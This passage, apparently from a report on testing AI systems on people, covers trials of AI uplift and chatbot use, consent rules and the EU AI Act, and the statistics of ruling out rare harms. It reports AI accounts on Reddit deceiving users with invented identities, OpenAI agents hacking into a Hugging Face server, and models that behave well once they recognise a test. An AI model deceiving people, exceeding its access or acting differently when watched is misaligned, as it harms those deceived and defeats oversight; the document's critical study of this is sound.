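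Four of the 77 volunteers with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The rates were similar, but with only nine successes the comparison could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

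They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead have made success about a quarter less likely. An analysis chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than one planned in advance, but other results also suggest that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Members of the AI group who succeeded at growing cells also tended to do so sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

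The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence of how much they could help a trained biologist. The substitute task was also easier than the dangerous one, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to connect the steps into one complete project. They caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

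### Four weeks with a chatbot

Some possible harms come from a person's relationship with a chatbot rather than from any single answer. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

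People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. The voice versions seemed at first to do better than text, but their advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations with the chatbot were slightly lonelier, but less emotionally dependent on it, than people who chose their own topics.

The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but not the amount of use, so this result does not prove that chatbots make people lonely. People who were already lonely may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also could not show how they would have fared without one. Testing that would require a comparison group whose members avoided a product that is free and on their phones.

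A review board approved this trial too, and the researchers required only a little use each day. A stopping rule like AMIE's would do little here, because a supervisor could read every message and see no reason to interrupt. A more suitable rule would set a limit on the questionnaire scores. Researchers would contact anyone whose loneliness or dependence rose past it, and a monitoring board could halt a whole condition if its average got much worse.

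### Whom and what these trials miss

Excluding vulnerable people makes a trial safer but limits what it can show. An ethics committee would be reluctant to let researchers give an untested chatbot to a suicidal teenager, yet the same teenager may be able to open an account on the day of release. Drug trials also leave a gap when they exclude pregnant women, as they often do, but a drug's label can warn the prescribing doctor, whereas people use chatbots without a prescriber.

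Other exclusions are accidental. The AMIE trial admitted only people with a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising doctor needed to share the patient's screen. More than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits during the trial were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants were 50 or older. Brodeur and colleagues also required patients to have English as their main language. Their results may therefore overstate how well the AI works for patients who find it hard to type or explain themselves.

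These trials were also short. Researchers followed patients in the second Kenyan trial for 14 days, the ChatGPT users for four weeks and the laboratory novices for eight. Eight weeks would have been too short to reveal the liver damage from fialuridine, which appeared in the 13th week. Dependence on a chatbot, or a clinician's loss of skill, could take even longer to appear.

Newer models can come out before a trial is published. Both Kenyan studies tested GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026, for the later one). The later trial enrolled its last patient on 16 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later. GPT-5 was ten months old when *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment in time.

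Models can change during a trial. AMIE's responses became slow after 50 conversations, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the switch left only about 50 conversations with each model. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as each came out, in the last weeks of the trial. This kept the test up to date but made it harder to tell which model produced any benefit.

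### How many trials full coverage would need

Suppose a developer wanted evidence from volunteers for every important use of a chatbot. It might list 20 uses, such as medical advice, emotional support, legal questions and homework. It might then divide users into five groups: children, older people, people with a mental illness, people who speak little English, and everyone else. If it released four versions a year, it would need

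20 uses × 5 groups × 4 versions = 400 trials a year.

At the size of the second Kenyan trial, that comes to about 3.9 million volunteers a year. That trial also took 12 weeks to enrol its patients and another two to follow up the last of them, so a developer releasing a new version every 13 weeks would get each result after replacing the model. The numbers are invented, but 20 uses is a low count, since "medical advice" alone covers everything from a sore throat to chemotherapy.

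The multiplication overstates the number of trials needed in one way, because it counts a separate trial for every combination. One trial can cover several combinations, as the ChatGPT trial did with its nine conditions, although that left only about 109 people in each. Results may also carry over from one use or version to another, but it is hard to know when they do.

Trials therefore cannot cover everything, but that is a poor reason to run none. A developer could test the three uses most likely to cause serious harm, each in the two most vulnerable groups that an ethics committee will accept. Doing this once a year would take six trials and about 58,000 volunteers annually. This would be expensive, but large drug companies run programmes on that scale, and a popular chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users. Even in medicine, where the case for such trials is strongest, many AI devices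 reach the market without a trial of patient outcomes.

The strongest objection is that each result would soon be out of date. This is true of a model's error rate, but less so of what a trial reveals about people. Clinicians who ignore alerts from GPT-4o may well ignore them from its successor, and a novice who learns a hand movement better from a video will probably still need the video with a later model. Trials can also show which cheap tests to trust. If a laboratory test correctly predicts the results of several trials, a developer has some reason to rely on it for the next version. Similarly, makers of flu vaccines regularly change the strains without repeating the full trials, because regulators accept other evidence that the updated vaccine will work. AI developers have no equally well-established substitute for trials, and the simulated patients that Bean and colleagues tested would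 not have qualified as one.

### Trials of a system that keeps changing

Another answer is to accept change as part of the trial. Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu proposed this in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, calling it "dynamic deployment". Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and put it into use. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that this suits language models badly, because their behaviour also depends on instructions, interfaces and users, all of which change. They would test the whole system, including the people who use it, and let it change in response to feedback while researchers keep measuring the results.

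Medicine already has a method for this in adaptive trials, in which researchers may change the treatment or group sizes while the trial is running, according to rules set beforehand. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial added new treatments and dropped others under a single plan. An AI trial could treat each update similarly. The new version might first run with its output hidden, as AI Consult did for Penda's control group. If it passed that check, some clinicians would get it while others kept the old version, and the researchers would compare the two groups' patients.

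Researchers need to compare each update with the old version, because averaging results across several updates could hide a harmful one among the good ones. Each comparison also needs enough patients. If an update doubled the Kenyan treatment failure rate from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,140 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the usual formula. The second Kenyan trial enrolled about 800 patients a week, so it could have filled both groups in three weeks and had an answer two weeks later. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% with the same probability would take about 13,800 patients per group and more than seven months of recruitment. Both patient counts are somewhat too low, because the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician are not independent.

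Dynamic deployment would therefore work best for common harms in organisations that already record what happens to people, such as hospitals. It would be much harder for a chatbot that people use at home, where nobody records whether they followed its advice or what happened to them afterwards. Dynamic deployment also makes testing a system harder to distinguish from using it, so an ethics committee would have to decide in advance which changes need its approval and when volunteers must consent again.

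## Consent and the law when AI is tried on the public

Whether testing AI on people requires an ethics committee's approval depends mostly on who runs the test, who pays for it and what it is for, and much less on how many people it could hurt. A university team usually needs approval and signed consent forms to have 50 people talk to a new chatbot, while a company can usually release the same chatbot to 50 million people without either.

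### What counts as research on people

The modern rules date from the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. In 1947 the judges set out ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that a subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The Code makes no exception for people who cannot consent, such as small children. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, allows a legal representative to consent for them. It also requires an independent committee to approve each study before it starts. The Declaration covers only medical research. Neither document is law, but many countries have included the same principles in their laws.

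The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which about 20 federal agencies share. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". People become human subjects when a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or manipulating their surroundings, or uses private information that identifies them. A review board must normally approve the study, and each subject must consent.

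A board can waive consent in some cases. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions for this. The study must carry no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without it, and the researchers must tell subjects more afterwards where appropriate. (The current rule adds a condition about identifiable data.)

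A company that changes its own product usually falls outside the Common Rule. The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and most companies test with their own money. A company can also say that it only wants to improve its product rather than do research. Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare what they do. These are randomised trials, but the users rarely know about them. However, the FDA requires consent in most trials of new drugs and medical devices, whoever pays, and Maryland extends the Common Rule to privately funded research.

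### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They tested whether emotions spread through a social network when people only read each other's posts.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook left some positive posts out of one group's feeds and some negative posts out of another's. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10 to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. All the posts stayed visible on the pages of the friends who wrote them.

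Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. These effects are tiny, and counting words is a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word. But an average cannot show how users who were already depressed were affected, and the paper mentions no attempt to exclude them.

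The paper counted users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, when they opened their accounts, as consent. Reporters then found that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal published an "expression of concern", in which it accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but said that the study might not have been fully consistent with the rule's principles on consent and opting out.

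A review board might well have approved the experiment under a waiver of consent, because the risk to most users was small and telling them beforehand which posts were missing would have changed how they behaved. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, argued at the time that a board could reasonably have done so. But Facebook could easily have told the users afterwards. Most of those who learned of the experiment did so from the news two years later, and only because the researchers published their results. A company that ran the same test and kept the results to itself would have avoided the controversy.

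### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum forbids undisclosed use of AI.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers, who have remained anonymous, used AI accounts to argue with members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their draft paper, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas,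 which members award to comments that change their view. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, a language model selected the best, and a researcher checked that it was not harmful.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but kept only 478, because the rest had since been deleted. This makes the comparison with humans less reliable. Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it had no detectable effect, because the difference of one percentage point was well within the margin of error.

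The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The moderators' post, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists some of the invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the post, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. iAfrica reports that the researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

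Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Reddit threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers wrote in their draft that no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI. But a Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

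The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experiments on them. It had no legal power to stop publication, and the university at first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

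Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. The archive is larger than the experimenters' draft suggests, perhaps because they wrote the draft while the experiment was still running. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnic background or a past trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority.

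These figures are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and Jaidka and Ahmed checked only samples. The archive also doesn't show which comments were personalised. But a program has no profession or childhood, so every personal identity it claimed was false. The success rates in the draft therefore partly measure how well invented life stories work, and are weaker evidence about an AI that is honest about what it is.

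The experiment looks much worse than Facebook's under the American conditions for waiving consent, though these did not bind a Swiss university. The invented trauma stories make it hard to argue that the study posed only "minimal risk". The study could probably also have been done without deceiving a forum. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which researchers told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, and still shifted some groups' views by up to 10 points.

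The Zurich researchers had a reasonable scientific worry that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion without entering anyone's forum. Some of the 3,160 participants used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This gap supports the case for realistic experiments. The study also shows that researchers can run them on study participants, although an ethics committee would still have to decide whether the deception was acceptable.

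In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend public-interest experiments in general. The moderators took a similar position, telling Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has its own rules for trying AI on people, which apply regardless of who pays for the test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, so the Act does not govern ordinary laboratory tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or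 simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

A developer can run such a test in a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority agrees a plan with the developer and supervises the work. Article 60 governs tests outside sandboxes, but only for two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists the first group by use, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The July amendments added the second group, which is high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing included toys and medical devices among its examples when it described the proposal. Article 60 might well apply to a hospital that wanted to try its letter-sorter on real patients before the supplier put it on the market, since software that ranks patients by urgency can count as a medical device.

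The developer must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. Where national law allows silent approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer is liable for any damage. It must report any serious incident and either act immediately to reduce the danger or suspend the test.

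Article 61 sets out what informed consent means in these tests. Before people take part, the developer must tell them:

- what the test is for and how long they will be in it
- what inconvenience it may cause
- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded
- that they may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason

Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement. If asking for consent would prevent the test, the developer may go ahead without it, provided that the test has no negative effect on the subjects and the developer deletes their data afterwards.

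The new Article 60a covers high-risk AI in products under Section B of Annex I, which mainly concerns transport, including road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. Each EU country can decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems outside sandboxes. A country that does must adopt a framework, notify the European Commission and require a testing plan agreed with the relevant authority. *Testing of High-risk AI Systems Covered by Union Harmonisation Legislation*, which reproduces the article, shows that the framework must include Article 60's consent rule but need not include its rule about reversing decisions, an understandable omission because a collision cannot be reversed.

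Consent is also difficult on a public road. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test. A passenger on a self-driving bus clearly participates, but a cyclist in front of the bus probably does not, despite facing at least as much risk.

Under the EU AI Act, a company is "placing on the market" a general-purpose model when it first supplies the model for use in the EU as part of its business, even if the model is free. The Act does not count this release as testing, and calling it a beta or a preview would probably not change that. Developers of general-purpose models have other duties under the Act, but Article 61 does not require them to get users' consent. Article 60 applies to tests before a product is placed on the market, so neither article covers A/B tests on a product that is already on the market.

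| Activity | Treatment under the Act | Consent as a test subject |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a chatbot in the developer's laboratory | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Not required by the Act |
| Trying a hiring tool on real applicants before it goes on the market | Article 60 | Required |
| Trying a high-risk driving system on public roads before it goes on the market | Article 60a, in countries that allow it | Required from those who take part |
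| Releasing a general-purpose model | Placing on the market | Not required |

A small pre-release trial of a general chatbot with outside volunteers is harder to classify. If it counts as real-world testing, Article 2(8) does not exempt it, yet Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. Under the Act, a real-world test is treated as a market release unless it meets the conditions for sandboxes or those of Article 60, so a cautious developer might apply for a sandbox. It is unclear whether the trial fits the Act's definition of real-world testing, because the definition refers to a system's "intended purpose" and a general-purpose chatbot has no single one.

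### Whether the public are unwitting subjects

Critics argue that releasing an AI system is an experiment on the public, even though the law does not treat it as one. Developers know that laboratory tests miss some harms, release the system anyway and learn from what goes wrong. Some philosophers of technology therefore describe society as a laboratory. Users can choose not to use a product, but bystanders have no such choice. In 2021 the US National Transportation Safety Board complained that Tesla was testing on public roads, with limited oversight, by releasing a beta version of its driving software to customers. Pedestrians near those cars had not agreed to the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test either when OpenAI's agents hacked into its server.

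Meyer and colleagues' *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) answers a related complaint, that companies and hospitals should not experiment on people without asking. It reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections could print the steps on every doctor's badge or hang them on a poster in every room. Participants generally accepted either policy for all patients, but were more likely to object if the director assigned patients to the two policies at random to find out which saved more lives. The studies found similar results in other fields, including the design of self-driving cars.

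Leaders who expect complaints only when they run a comparison have a reason to impose an untested policy on everyone. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot update would double the rate of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000. If a company with ten million users gives the update to all of them, about 1,000 more people will come to harm, and the company may never find out why. If it instead gives the update to 500,000 users chosen at random and follows another 500,000 who keep the old version, it should see about 100 cases with the update and 50 without it. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the company could withdraw the update after about 50 extra cases.

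Researchers disagree about how common this dislike of experiments is. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition, and Nina Mazar and colleagues reported in 2023 that the aversion does not appear to generalise. Whatever people feel about experiments, the arithmetic depends on the company being willing to act on the result and able to count the harm. Harm is often difficult to count when people use a chatbot at home.

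The argument also applies only when both options would be acceptable as policies. It therefore doesn't cover the Zurich experiment, because the forum would never have accepted AI accounts posing as rape survivors, even outside an experiment. Facebook's experiment is harder to judge. The company already chose which posts people saw and might have adopted either filter for ordinary business reasons, but few users would knowingly have accepted a feed with the cheerful posts removed.

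Meyer's argument supports releasing a new model to a randomly chosen group first and comparing that group's results with everyone else's, rather than releasing it to everyone at once. A release to everyone has no control group and often no agreed endpoint, so it is more like the untested policy in her studies than the experiment. Starting with a random group would also meet part of the critics' complaint.

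The public bears a risk it did not choose, as the critics say, but requiring everyone's consent would not work. Chatbot users could tick a box, as Facebook users did, without understanding what they were agreeing to. People who will later be targeted by scams written with a chatbot cannot be asked at all, because nobody knows who they will be. Requiring consent from everyone at risk would also prevent the introduction of a new car or a new school curriculum.

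Medical researchers have other ways to protect people who cannot consent. Sen and colleagues note that researchers who deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine monitor them to stop the disease spreading to others. American rules also allow some emergency treatments to be tested on unconscious patients without consent, if the researchers first consult representatives of the community, announce the trial publicly and have independent experts monitor the results. The Zurich researchers could similarly have consulted the forum's moderators, who say they would have refused. A developer about to release a general-purpose model has no obvious group to consult, so independent reviewers or a regulator would have to judge the risk for the public.

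## How many trials it takes to rule out a rare harm

People judging a new model's risk to the public will often have results from a test in which nothing went wrong. Such a test limits how high the failure rate could be, but never proves that it is zero. The limit depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in each conversation with probability *p*, and testers run *n* conversations that are independent of one another. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

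(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The chance that the model's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Kaur traces the rule to "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

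To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, testers need about 3 million conversations without a failure. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week with the model, a rate of one in a million means about 1,200 failures a week. To lower that limit to one failure a week, the developer would need 3.6 billion test conversations without a failure, three times as many conversations as the public has in a week.

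These figures assume that no conversation in the test fails. If one does, the developer needs about 4.7 million conversations to support the same bound. Measuring a rate also takes more trials than bounding it, because testers need to see several failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, which would produce the event about ten times.

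A large developer can run 3 million short conversations, but checking them is harder. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would leave about 3,000 for people to read. If the judge also misses half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from one in a million to two. The bound applies to real use only if the test conversations resemble the ones people will have.

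### The same limit in other fields

By 1972, tests at high doses of radiation implied that 150 millirem, close to the yearly limit for the public at the time, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. The physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote that year that confirming this directly, at the 95% confidence level, would take about 8 billion mice. He called such questions "trans-scientific" because scientists can state them but cannot answer them. This problem is harder than the one the rule of three solves, because some mutations occur anyway and the experiment must detect a small increase. An increase half as large would take four times as many mice.

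Software engineers found a similar limit in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems, such as aircraft flight controls, that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

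Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception, a system that handles few inputs in use but can be tested very quickly. If it received one input a day and testers could run ten a second, the same test would take 1.3 years. Flight control is not such a system because it handles ten or more inputs every second. A chatbot is closer to the exception, since its developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

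Some engineers hoped to avoid the testing by having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about once in several billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm the independence. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI developers face the same problem when they add a filter to a model. If the model fails once in a thousand conversations and the filter misses one failure in a thousand, the combined rate is one in a million only if the two don't tend to fail on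 the same conversations.

The best-known calculation for self-driving cars comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. In the United States, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car's death rate is no higher. The rule of three again gives this figure, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

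A test needs far fewer miles if it counts a more common outcome. Americans reported about 77 road injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries gives about 4 million miles. But that helps with deaths only if a car that rarely injures people also rarely kills them. A fault that appears only at motorway speed could cause more deaths than the injury rate would lead us to expect.

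### How vaccine makers ruled out a rare injury

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against it, went on sale in the United States in 1998. The vaccine sometimes caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The trials before licensing had recorded a few cases among vaccinated infants, too few to rule out chance. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the package insert therefore listed it as a possible side effect, and the US reporting system for vaccines added a search term for it. Less than a year after sales began, the system had 15 reports and the authorities suspended vaccination. *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives the final estimate of the risk as one case per 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants.

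The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants before licensing. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, most of whom worked for RotaTeq's maker, Merck, explain the design of the RotaTeq trial in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008). Half the infants got the vaccine and half got a placebo. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

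Intussusception also happens without any vaccine, so the researchers expected about eight cases among 60,000 infants even if RotaTeq was harmless. The trial's monitoring board could recommend stopping if the vaccine group's share of the cases crossed a set limit. At the end, the trial also had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine did not raise the risk more than tenfold. With eight cases, that meant no more than four in the vaccine group. If the result was unclear, Merck would enrol another 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000.

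The stopping rule made the trial stricter than the tenfold limit alone would have. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, while one that multiplied the risk by six or more almost always stopped the trial early. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of harm would have crossed the limit 85 to 91% of the time.

RotaTeq passed its trial, in which the risk of intussusception was similar in both groups. Later studies did find a risk, though a smaller one than RotaShield's. *Childhood Intussusception* reports one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants for both new vaccines in some countries, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about one to six. The trial gave RotaTeq to about 35,000 infants, so a risk of two in 100,000 would have caused less than one extra case. The trial had ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's,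 as intended, and the World Health Organization recommended both new vaccines.

The trial needed 70,000 infants rather than millions partly because the researchers knew what to look for. RotaShield had already caused the harm, doctors could diagnose it clearly, and most cases had appeared within a week of a dose. A developer whose last model caused a specific, recognisable harm could design a similar test for the next one, but would not have this information about a harm that no model has yet caused.

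### What a clean result is worth

A reviewer may also want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur's answer is a likelihood ratio, the measure that Liu and Fan used for side effects in animals. Here it is the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the chance of one from a safe model:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p* unsafe) / (1 − *p* safe)]ⁿ

The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence of safety.

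Suppose an unsafe model would answer 0.1% of prompts harmfully and an acceptably safe one 0.05%. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, the unsafe model has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers and the safe one a 77% chance, so the ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77. A reviewer who started with even odds that the model was unsafe should lower that probability to about 44% after seeing no harmful answers. The similarity between the two models only partly explains why this evidence is so weak, since the ratio would still be 0.59 if the safe model never answered harmfully.

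The same benchmark is far more informative about common harms. If the unsafe model's rate is 1% and the safe one's is 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and a reviewer who started with even odds should end up with a probability below 7% that the model is the unsafe one. A simpler standard is that a model with a 1% harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing, which takes 299 prompts. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for different standards. All rows but the first compare the unsafe model with one that has half its harm rate.

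| What the clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut those odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut those odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

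How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the amount of evidence in the last row.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one test result can change the odds that a model is unsafe, given a testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve those odds if the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements. But if one is, a developer should look for other evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark.

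One harmful answer in 520 trials can also count for or against a model's safety, depending on the rates being compared. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%, a single harmful answer makes the model look less safe, and is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it makes the model look safer, because an unsafe model would have given about five.

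Red teaming can provide much more evidence per trial than a benchmark if it succeeds far more often against unsafe models than safe ones. If a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match that at the 0.1% rate. For a second team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore does not show that a red team's failure is strong evidence of safety. The percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not estimates for any published method.

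To measure the real percentages, a developer would need to run the campaign on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories often build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. An acceptable model is harder to find because its safety is in doubt. A new model that recognises the test and behaves well would also make the campaign look more selective than it is. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the previous answer.

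Kaur's calculations for benchmarks assume that every prompt is an independent trial, but many prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts. Kaur also acknowledges that the harm rates are assumptions, since published estimates are sparse. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but anyone can check its main results with a calculator. Kaur says the limits would shift if testers found a method that took less than ten times the effort to test for a harm ten times rarer.

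### Forecasting from the worst queries

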